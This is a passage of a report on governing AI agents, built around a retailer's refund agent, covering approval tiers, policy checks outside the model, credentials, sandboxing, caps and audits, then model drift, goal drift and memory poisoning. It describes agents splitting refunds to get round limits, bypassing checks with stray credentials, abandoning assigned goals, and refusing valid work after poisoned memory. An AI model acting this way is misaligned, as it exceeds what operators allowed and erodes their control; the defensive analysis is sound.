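| Send a refund to a new bank account | High | Rarely | Any customer whose order a thief can name | Forbidden |
| Edit or delete payment logs | High | No | Every case | Forbidden |

Tiers can fail when individually harmless actions add up to a harmful one, as when the agent splits a $400 refund into eight automatic $50 payments. The limit should therefore apply to the total refunded on an order, so that after one $50 refund, any further refund on that order needs approval. A customer with many small orders could still collect many small refunds, so the retailer may also want a monthly limit per customer.

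### What an autonomy level leaves out

Several researchers have proposed scales that rate an agent's autonomy with a single number. The idea is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are a later example.

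*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who runs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback while the agent leads. At level 4, the user only approves, and at level 5, the user only observes.

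Their most useful argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

An earlier scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, names its levels after the role of the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside the scale by Feng and colleagues. "Consultant" is level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where the AI helps only when a person calls on it, but level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where the person is the consultant and the AI leads the work. A supplier and a customer who both wrote "consultant level" into a contract could mean nearly opposite things.

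Definitions of level 4 also differ. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues, describes an agent that needs the user's approval in specified risk scenarios. In *Defining AI Agents*, the user has to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it can't resolve. Under the first definition, a designer decides when the agent must stop and ask. The second lets the agent continue for as long as it finds a way forward, as Andrew's agent did.

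A single level also hides the differences between actions. The refund agent is at about level 5 for a $38 refund and level 4 for a $200 refund, and it cannot issue a $900 refund. Levels work better for driving because driving is one task. A higher level also doesn't always call for stricter controls, although the risk framework suggests it does. The unsupervised calculator needs fewer controls than a level 2 agent that can move money.

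Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves. Such a certificate could help a retailer choose between suppliers, but "level 4" is too vague for an auditor to use as grounds for failing anyone. A policy document can use the level as a convenient label, but the requirement is the list of actions and tiers.

### Raising autonomy, and lowering it again

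The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to deploy agents in phases, increasing access and autonomy with each one, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope or roll it back. They don't specify how much evidence justifies moving to the next phase, so operators must make that difficult judgment themselves.

The refund agent's approval tier can supply the evidence. Suppose the retailer wants to make refunds between $50 and $100 automatic. The agent already proposes these refunds and staff approve or reject them, so the retailer can take a random sample of proposals and have an experienced employee examine each one closely. If 300 proposals contain no errors, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (An agent that got 1% of refunds wrong would get 300 in a row right only about one time in 20.) This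 estimate holds only if later cases resemble the sample and the examiner catches the errors. Ordinary approvals are weaker evidence, because an approver in a hurry may agree with whatever appears on the screen.

The evidence doesn't apply to $400 refunds, where fraudsters have more to gain and will try harder. Results from one model version are also weak evidence of how the next will behave. Changing one limit at a time makes sense, because a retailer that raised the refund amount and the hourly cap together would struggle to tell which change caused a problem.

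Lowering autonomy should be easier than raising it. A named person should have to approve an increase, on the basis of written evidence, while software can make a reduction at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour appears. Reasonable triggers for the refund agent include:

- a new model, tool or set of instructions, because the evidence describes the old version
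- an error rate in sampled refunds above the level the retailer accepted
- a sudden rise in refused requests, which suggests a fault or an attacker probing the limits
- a successful prompt injection
- a failure of the logs, without which nobody can check the other triggers.

The agent must not be able to alter any of this. The agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. Slow changes may not set off any of these triggers, and permissions tend to grow over time, so other controls are needed to catch both.

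The retailer needs to plan for the extra work that reducing the limit creates. If all 800 small refunds a day suddenly needed approval at three minutes each, the approvals would take staff 40 hours a day. If the retailer has no spare staff and has not allowed refunds to wait, a manager will be tempted to restore the old limit before anyone has found the fault.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

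The easiest way to impose a $50 limit on refunds is to write "never refund more than $50 without approval" in the agent's instructions. A good model will usually follow that instruction, but nothing blocks the payment when it doesn't.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that models trained to rank some instructions above others propose fewer unauthorised actions, which reduces the load on other defences. It argues against relying on training alone because compliance remains probabilistic, nobody can formally verify it against every possible attack, and it leaves no record of a policy decision for auditors.

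Even a small chance of breaking a rule leads to regular violations when an agent handles many cases. If a model broke a rule in one case out of 1,000, an agent that handled 2,000 cases a day would break it about twice a day. Attackers can make violations more frequent because they choose the input text and can keep trying. Asking a model whether it would break a rule is a poor test of what an agent will do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites evaluations in which a model's refusal in text did not reliably predict whether an agent would take the forbidden action.

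Instructions are still worth writing, because a model that has been given the limit can propose a refund that will go through and explain the delay to the customer. But the retailer should rely on them only to reduce refused requests, and should put the limit itself in code that the model can't change.

### Identity, credentials and delegated authority

Software must be able to identify the refund agent before it can enforce limits on it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes how people often take a shortcut by sharing their own logins with agents. If an employee called Priya did this, the payment log would show her name on every refund the agent issued, and the retailer could not suspend the agent without locking her out. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

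The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would add a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key not on it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and ties the agent's identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, which other systems check at every critical operation. If someone altered the agent, the claims would no longer match and the payment service could refuse it. This would be a good defence against unannounced updates, but a retailer that rents its model can use it only if the supplier honestly reports the model's exact version.

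The type of credential also matters. Many developers give an agent a long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a service. NIST notes that these keys don't prove identity, usually grant broad access, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short-lived token expires within minutes. Some standards also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. These measures mainly protect against theft, because a misbehaving agent with a valid identity can still get a new token whenever it needs one.

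A credential can also carry delegated authority, meaning permission to act for a particular person. OWASP recommends running such actions in that user's context, with the minimum privileges necessary. Suppose the refund agent is handling a complaint from a customer, Omar. The scaffold obtains a token that covers only Omar's orders, so if his email asks for another customer's address, the agent can't retrieve it. This guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. Omar's identity limits which orders the agent can see, but the authority to pay a refund comes from the retailer, because Omar can't authorise his own.

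Much of the necessary technology exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person grant a program limited access without handing over a password. NIST mentions an extension that allows much finer grants. One could permit "refund up to $50 on this order", where an ordinary grant might cover "payments" in general. NIST also mentions work on tokens that carry the limits along a chain of agents, so that authority shrinks each time one agent passes a task to another.

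There is less agreement on how to apply all this to agents. In February, NIST was still asking the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity must include. The problem is hardest for consumer services, because an agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. Even if the gym had had a special rule for agents, it could not have applied it to Andrew's.

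### Checking each call outside the model

The central control is a piece of ordinary software between the agent and its tools, which examines each request before anything happens. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives a compact definition:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The function takes a tool call T (with its name, values and context), the agent's "passport" P (which records its identity, capabilities and limits) and a set of policy rules Π. It returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L.

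The conditions attached to the definition matter more than the formula. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so no language model may take part in the decision. If the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable, the answer must be "deny". The call must also be unable to run without an "allow". Fixed answers help an auditor, who can test a $500.01 refund once and expect the same result next week if nobody has changed the rules.

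The simplest rule is an allowlist of tools, with everything else refused. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that this is too coarse because a model allowed to use a payment tool can still send money to any recipient. Its system therefore sets rules for each value in a call. It fixes some values in advance, requires others to come from a named field in an earlier tool result, and leaves harmless ones to the model. It also limits the number of calls made under each permission. For a refund, the recipient would have to be the payment card in the order record, the amount could not exceed the price paid, and the model could choose the wording of the message to the customer.

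ToolFence writes a new set of these rules for each task, using a separate model call that receives the user's request but no outside material. This works well for a personal assistant whose user is trustworthy, but badly for the refund agent, because the request is the customer's email, which is what an attacker would write. The retailer should write its rules by hand and apply them to every case.

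Rules can also conflict, so their order matters. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, sorts each call into allow, prompt or deny, and applies its hard safety checks before any ordinary rule. A $900 refund would fail those checks even if someone had later added a rule approving all refunds for loyal customers. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* similarly uses two layers of policy. The data owner sets the outer limits, and each agent's policy can only tighten them. The retailer's finance department could set the refund limit at $500, and the customer service team could lower it to $300 but not raise it to $600.

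A system has to check an agent's permissions on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent whose permissions were checked only at start-up. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component and, because the start-up approvals are still valid, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Under these rules, a $38 refund to the original card passes, and the software calls the payment service. A $120 refund waits until an employee approves that exact amount and recipient, and any change to either cancels the approval. A $900 refund fails, and the case goes to staff.

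None of this establishes that the $38 kettle was cracked. *PolicyGuide* (2026) does more to check the facts behind a request. It blocks any tool that changes data until facts confirmed by other tools show that the policy's conditions for that tool are met. For a refund, the conditions could be that the order exists, arrived within the last 30 days and has not already been refunded. A separate model judges whether the conditions hold, so the approach can handle policies written in ordinary language, but the decision again depends on a model's judgement. The retailer could check dates, amounts and earlier refunds in code and use a model only for questions such as whether a photograph shows a crack. That model should be able to hold up a refund but never to approve one that the code has refused.

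Companies have started to standardise where such checks attach to an agent. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard defines "hooks", points at which an agent's platform must pause and check a policy, for example before the agent calls a tool or stores a memory. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* lists the possible verdicts as allow, deny or modify. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification uses allow, warn, deny and escalate.

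The difference affects the refund agent because "escalate" matches its approval tier and the other set has no obvious equivalent. "Modify" also needs care, because software that quietly cut a $60 refund to $50 would stay within the limit but underpay the customer. A contract that required only "ACS compliance" would not make clear which of the two the supplier had promised.

### Sandboxes, network limits and caps

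A check works only if the agent can't bypass it. Suppose the refund agent can run commands on a server, and a file on that server contains an old key for the payment service. The agent could then pay customers directly, without the request going through the policy software. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

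A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. NIST suggests one for agents that work on a person's own machine, where they might otherwise be able to do everything that person can. The refund agent has no reason to run code, so restricting its tools is easier than sandboxing it. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, and to build a tool for the specific job.

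The retailer can close the remaining routes by blocking all outgoing connections from the agent's environment except those to the order system, the mail service and the policy software. Only the policy software holds the credential for the payment service, so a direct request from the agent would fail even if it reached that service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs, which keeps a faulty or hijacked agent from erasing evidence of what it did.

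Isolation doesn't prevent harm done through a connection the agent is allowed to use. Andrew's agent had to connect to the gym's booking system to do its job, and a sandbox that allowed that connection would have allowed the cancellation too. The retailer therefore needs caps as well. OWASP says that rate limits don't prevent excessive agency and only reduce the damage.

The retailer caps automatic refunds at 200 an hour. Its agent normally issues 800 small refunds a day, about 33 an hour if they arrive evenly, so the cap is about six times the usual rate. At $50 each, 200 refunds come to $10,000, the most the agent can pay out automatically in an hour. If a typical small refund is $25, a normal hour costs about $830. A second cap of, say, $3,000 an hour would stop a run of $50 refunds after 60.

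The software should apply the hourly cap to refunds issued in the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour instead, the agent can issue 200 refunds at 1:59 and another 200 at 2:00. All copies of the agent have to share one counter, or five copies could issue 1,000 refunds an hour. The software also has to add each refund to the count before paying it, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both be approved as the 200th.

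Refunds to honest customers may also reach the cap, for instance after the retailer recalls a faulty kettle. Further refunds then wait for staff, and a manager can raise the cap for a fixed period under their own name. The earlier alert at 100 refunds in 60 minutes gives the manager some warning.

### Do tight limits make an agent useless?

Limits on an agent can reduce the amount of work it saves. Before the new limits, the refund agent completed 1,700 of its 2,000 daily cases (85%) without human involvement. Now the 400 larger refunds need a person, so it completes 1,300 (65%). If 380 of those refunds fall in the approval tier and each takes three minutes to approve, approvals alone use 19 hours of staff time a day.

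Excessive caution can also weaken security. NIST warns that people who face constant approval requests start clicking "allow" out of habit. For consumer services, it says the secure option also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their credentials. The same is probably true inside a company, where an employee with a queue of angry customers might let the agent use their own login to get around a limit.

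*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) states the trade-off as an optimisation problem:

minimise |Effects(P)| subject to Utility(u, P) ≥ θ and P ⪯ A

Here u is the user's request, P is the policy for the current session, and A is a wider policy that P may not exceed. (The paper writes the two policies with subscripts.) The aim is to find the policy that permits the fewest effects while keeping the agent's usefulness at or above a threshold θ. This is a helpful way to think about least privilege because it makes usefulness a requirement. However, it doesn't determine how high θ should be, which is what a sales manager and a security manager actually disagree about. The formula also gives every effect equal weight, so a harmless lookup counts as much as a deleted log. The paper's system only approximates this ideal, using fixed categories of intent and limits on resources.

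Tests of such controls should measure both forbidden effects and the useful tasks that agents complete, because a system that blocked everything would score perfectly on a test of forbidden effects alone. The evaluation in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* records both.

The retailer can recover some of the lost time as it gathers evidence. Suppose 150 of the 380 daily approvals are for $100 or less. If the sampled cases justify automating those, approvals fall to 230 a day and take 11.5 hours. Some limits, such as barring the agent from editing payment logs, barely restrict legitimate work, because no honest customer needs those edits. A firm cap may make an agent more useful, because a retailer that knows its largest possible hourly loss can automate small refunds without trusting the model completely.

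The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a stricter view and tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now. This advice seems right for payments to new bank accounts, but the retailer would have little reason to use an agent if it applied the same rule to every $12 refund.

### Requirements an auditor can check

The retailer chose the figures below, and another company would choose different ones. The auditor uses a test copy of the system and sends most of the requests straight to the policy software, as though the model had produced them, so the results don't depend on whether the auditor manages to trick the model.

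| Requirement | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A register lists every action the agent's tools and credentials allow, with its ratings and tier. Software refuses anything unlisted. | Compare the register with the tool definitions and the credential's real permissions. Attempt an unlisted action, which must fail. | The register, its owner's approval and the log of the refusal |
| The agent has its own identity, and its tokens expire within 10 minutes. | Reuse a token after 11 minutes. Use a valid token from one case to open another customer's order. Both must fail. | Identity records, token settings and test results |
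| Refunds up to $50 per order are automatic, those above $50 and up to $500 need approval, and larger ones fail. | Request $50, $50.01, $500 and $500.01 on separate orders. Then request two $50 refunds on one order, where the second must wait for approval. | The policy rules and a signed log entry for each decision |
| Refunds go only to the original payment method. | Request a $20 refund to a different card, which must fail. | The rule and the log of the refusal |
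| All copies of the agent together issue at most 200 automatic refunds in any 60 minutes. | Send 201 small refunds through two copies, starting shortly before the hour. The last must wait for staff. | The shared counter's records and any temporary increases, with names and end dates |
| The agent can't pay anyone if the policy software fails. | Switch the policy software off and request a $10 refund, which must fail. | The test record |
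| The agent can't reach the payment service or the open internet directly. | Attempt both connections from inside the agent's environment. | Network rules and connection logs |
| A named person approves each increase in autonomy. Listed triggers reduce it automatically. | Register a new model version. Small refunds must move to the approval tier. | The evidence behind each increase and the dates of all changes |

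The retailer also has to justify its limits in writing. For the $50 limit, it could show the error rate in sampled refunds and the loss it is prepared to accept. For the cap of 200, it could show the highest number of genuine refunds in any hour over the past year. If that number was 90, the auditor should ask why the cap isn't closer to 100.

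## How an agent's behaviour changes after approval

Hard limits stop an agent from breaking certain rules, but its behaviour can still change within those limits, as the refund agent's did between January and June. Such model drift can have several causes, most of which don't involve a change to the model itself.

### What drift used to mean

The term "model drift" comes from predictive systems, such as a model that scores card payments for fraud. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan et al., 2026) notes that engineers typically trained these models offline and left them unchanged after release. If fraudsters then switched from buying expensive televisions to buying cheap gift cards, the model kept applying its old rule and missed the fraud. Its owner could find the problem by comparing old payments with recent ones.

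The refund agent can drift in this way too. After Christmas, it might receive hundreds of complaints from people who were given a gift and never placed the order. The fraud model's owner controlled it, and it kept no notes and used no tools. The refund agent, however, runs on a model that the retailer rents from a supplier, which can alter it. Staff and other companies edit the agent's instructions and tools, and its memory grows with every case. The classic meaning of drift covers only one of the seven changes below.

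| What changes | Who can see it | Who can prevent it | How fast it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retunes the model | The provider; customers only through notices or their own tests | The provider; a customer can delay it by choosing a fixed version | At once | Tests of live services |
| Serving software or hardware | The provider, sometimes weeks late | The provider | At once, often for only some requests | A provider's account of real faults |
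| Prompts, settings, tools or connected services | Whoever runs that part | The same party, by testing changes first | At once | A provider's account of real changes |
| The mix of incoming cases | The retailer | Nobody, though the retailer can restrict which cases the agent takes | Days to months | Experience with predictive models |
| Memory builds up | The retailer, if it keeps and reads the notes | The retailer, by limiting or clearing memory | A few sessions to months | Experiments and simulations |
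| The agent loses hold of its goal | Anyone who reads the full record of the task | The designer, in part, through clearer goals and shorter tasks | Within one task | Simulations |
| Permissions grow | The retailer's account administrators | The retailer | In steps, over months | Almost no measurements |

### When the provider changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly did not do this, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June.

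The first version of the paper used only prime numbers, which made the change in GPT-4's answers look like a collapse in mathematical ability. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reports the same test on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. The paper also marked code as failing if it came with extra text, without checking whether the code itself was correct. The essay distinguishes capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt) and finds evidence of change only in behaviour.

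Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the accuracy figures above come from the expanded test. The March version of GPT-4 still did well, probably because randomly chosen composites include many easy even numbers, whereas the critics had excluded any number with a small factor.

The criticism is sound, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who runs an agent. If a new model paid out on doubtful complaints that the old one would have passed to staff, the retailer would lose money even though the new model was just as capable.

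The 2023 study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time, so a customer who had chosen the March version would have seen no change until OpenAI withdrew it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is therefore wrong to cite the study's fall in directly runnable code, from 52% to 10%, as drift "without any version change". But its broader contrast between models and ordinary software is fair. Developers normally test a new version of ordinary software before choosing to adopt it, whereas a model provider can change the weights, safety policies or serving software behind the same address.

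Some model names are aliases, general names that a provider can point at newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers examined also offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation. The study measured what providers disclose, so it can't show how often behaviour changes.

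Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured a large change in the behaviour of the model behind one alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In October 2025 they ran 14 long conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with another project's August run of the same prompts. In August, the model produced roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, had hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a fault in the method caused the difference.

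The sample is small, but it comes from a real service. The change was an improvement, which is easy to overlook when people use "drift" to mean decline. An approval based on the August results would have been out of date whether performance had improved or declined.

Choosing a dated model version should prevent the model from changing after approval, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception. The experiment measured how strongly a dated version of GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, influenced another agent's preferences. The measured influence averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026, but eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model. This inference rests on a single case, and a change in serving software or answer format could also have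 produced the zeros by breaking the measurement.

Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own examples. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested them on other matters, such as whether they would seek more access than a task needed. Training on harmful advice changed their behaviour far more than training on correct advice did.

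One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training examples were harmful, and the change appeared only when the harmful share reached 90%. Its behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose when reasoning was turned off. Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how common it is. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and an agent that passed its tests with reasoning on could behave differently without it.

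### When the model stays the same

Faults in the software and hardware that run a model can change its answers while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025. On 5 August, the company's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.

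Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word fragment. Engineers had exposed the compiler bug by removing an older workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

The error affected some customers much more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anyone sent there once was likely to be sent there again, because the system tended to keep a conversation on the same server. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two retailers using the same model through different companies could have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

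Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company took about a month to correct the routing on its own service. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the answers became, but its account is first-hand evidence from a live system. An agent has less chance to recover from a mistake, because a mistaken refund may leave the retailer's account before the agent's next step.

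Changes to the scaffold can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept acting while losing track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
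- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The model service that other developers use was unaffected. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the short instruction. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. A retailer that writes its own scaffold would at least have a record of such edits, but one that buys a finished agent may depend on its supplier to tell it about them.

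Changes to connected services can also change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the company behind the retailer's order system renames the field that records earlier refunds. The agent can no longer find the field, so it treats every order as never refunded and starts proposing second refunds, even though neither the retailer nor the model provider has changed anything.

### What memory does over time

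An agent's notes can change its behaviour even when each note seemed reasonable at the time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways this happens without an attacker. Repeated summaries lose detail. An agent can also turn a clumsy workaround into a habit, and biases that build up in its notes can make it stray from its original instructions.

The refund agent's first note might read "refunded without a return because the cracked kettle was a fire risk". A summary shortens this to "refund cracked kettles without a return". A month later, another summary merges it with similar notes into "refund damaged goods without a return", and the agent stops asking customers to return broken lamps and toasters. The retailer could detect the change by comparing the notes with the original case files, if it kept those files.

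The speed of this process is uncertain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats the figure as a rough order of magnitude. The refund agent handles that many cases in half a day, but it may take longer to diverge, because the result depends on how varied the simulated experiences were, and the retailer's complaints may be far more uniform.

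### Losing the goal in a long task

Goal drift can happen within a single task. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model later works with. In "binding drift", the goal is still there but the model connects it to the wrong thing. For example, an agent may still have the instruction to refund a cracked kettle but select the customer's toaster. Repeating the goal might help with commitment drift but wouldn't necessarily correct binding drift.

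Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of its investments, then used emails and news articles to nudge it towards the opposite goal. The nudges never directly told it to change. The main score compares two runs:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of its available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal when nobody interferes, and φ_e is the same share during the test. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and the score is zero if the share rises.

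The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal. Scores fell sharply when the models were told to ignore emissions completely. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its assigned goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments).

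Agents drifted more by failing to sell their old investments than by buying the wrong new ones. People reading the logs may miss this kind of drift, because an agent that fails to act may leave no entry.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with one equally long message of meaningless repetition, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy patterns from their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

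Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. Replacing a faulty model may therefore not fix the problem if the new model is given the old one's history.

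In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents in a more realistic setting, with 12 tasks in a small test codebase. In one experiment, the agents were told to skip a security check for speed, while comments in the code contained arguments for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions in all ten runs at the start but broke them in all ten by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke theirs in that experiment.

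The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, so departing from an instruction isn't always harmful. This drift is still a weakness, because an attacker who can edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction.

All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier in simulations that applied deliberate, persistent pressure, so their percentages don't predict how often current agents drift at work. Most of the refund agent's cases also take only a few steps, which makes it less exposed to drift than an agent that spends days reconciling a year of payments.

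### Drift in teams of agents

When several agents share a task, each usually has a smaller goal of its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. A search agent may keep looking for evidence it already has. In a team, a checking agent may start rejecting good results. If the retailer added a checking agent, it could turn down valid refunds while appearing to be properly strict.

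The most precise figures on drift in teams of agents are the least trustworthy, because they come from a simulation. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows and found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures are projections from a model of how agents might behave, and the simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct. They are useful for deciding what to measure in a real team, but they are not a sound basis for a standard that requires a new test every 73 interactions.

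### How permissions grow

An agent's permissions can grow while its responses to any given email stay the same. Each addition may have a good reason. During a kettle recall, a manager raises the hourly cap on refunds and forgets to set an end date. Another team gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit. Then the supplier of the order system updates a tool the agent already uses so that it can also change delivery addresses. By June the agent can do several things that nobody tested in January, and its refund figures may not show any change until it uses one of them.

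NIST suggests regular permission reviews that also cover an agent's tools and delegated privileges, but it doesn't specify how often to hold them or give figures on how quickly permissions grow. Permission growth should still be the easiest of the seven changes to control, because the retailer holds the relevant records and can refuse each addition. The main difficulty is that different teams may own the cap, the tool list and the credential, so somebody has to look at all three together.

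### Drift, chance and poisoned memory

An agent's daily figures vary even when the agent hasn't changed. If each of its 2,000 daily cases independently had a 60% chance of ending in a refund, the total would fall between about 1,157 and 1,243 on 95% of days. Real complaints arrive in clusters, so the normal range is probably wider. A single day with 1,230 refunds is therefore no evidence of a change, but a lasting rise to 1,400 shows that something has changed. The refund count alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

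A model's answers can also vary when it receives the same question twice. Kaplan cites a later edition of the ChatGPT study in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A comparison between two versions has to allow for this, so Kaplan first compares two samples from one unchanged model. Random variation can also hide real faults for weeks. In both of its incidents, Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

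An attacker can change an agent's behaviour after approval by planting false notes in its memory. Abuadbba and colleagues describe an agent that handles security alerts and has a planted note that one type of alert is always harmless. The agent keeps suppressing valid warnings, even though its model and tools haven't changed. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack, in which one invented policy rule made an agent reject legitimate requests in later sessions. The paper also describes agents drifting without an attacker, as errors build up in their working context.

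*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) compares poisoned memory with memory built up through ordinary use, across 56 combinations of memory entry and model. With poisoned memory, a safety score fell to 19.3% of its starting value within five sessions and stayed there through the twentieth. With clean memory, it rose slightly, to about 114%. A sudden fall is therefore some evidence of an attack, but not proof, because six combinations showed signs of a successful attack though nobody had planted anything. A patient attacker could also spread the false entries over months.

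Suppose the refund agent's memory contains the note "this brand of kettle often cracks, so don't ask for a photo". The note could come from forty honest customers with kettles from a bad batch, or from one fraudster with forty email addresses. Either way, the payment log shows small, permitted refunds by an agent with a valid identity. To check whether the customers and kettles were real, the retailer's staff need each note to record which cases produced it.

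Even then, deleting every suspicious note may remove things the agent was right to learn. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists as open questions how to tell legitimate learning from an attacker's influence and how to undo the damage without losing useful information.

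## Detecting drift and deciding when to test again

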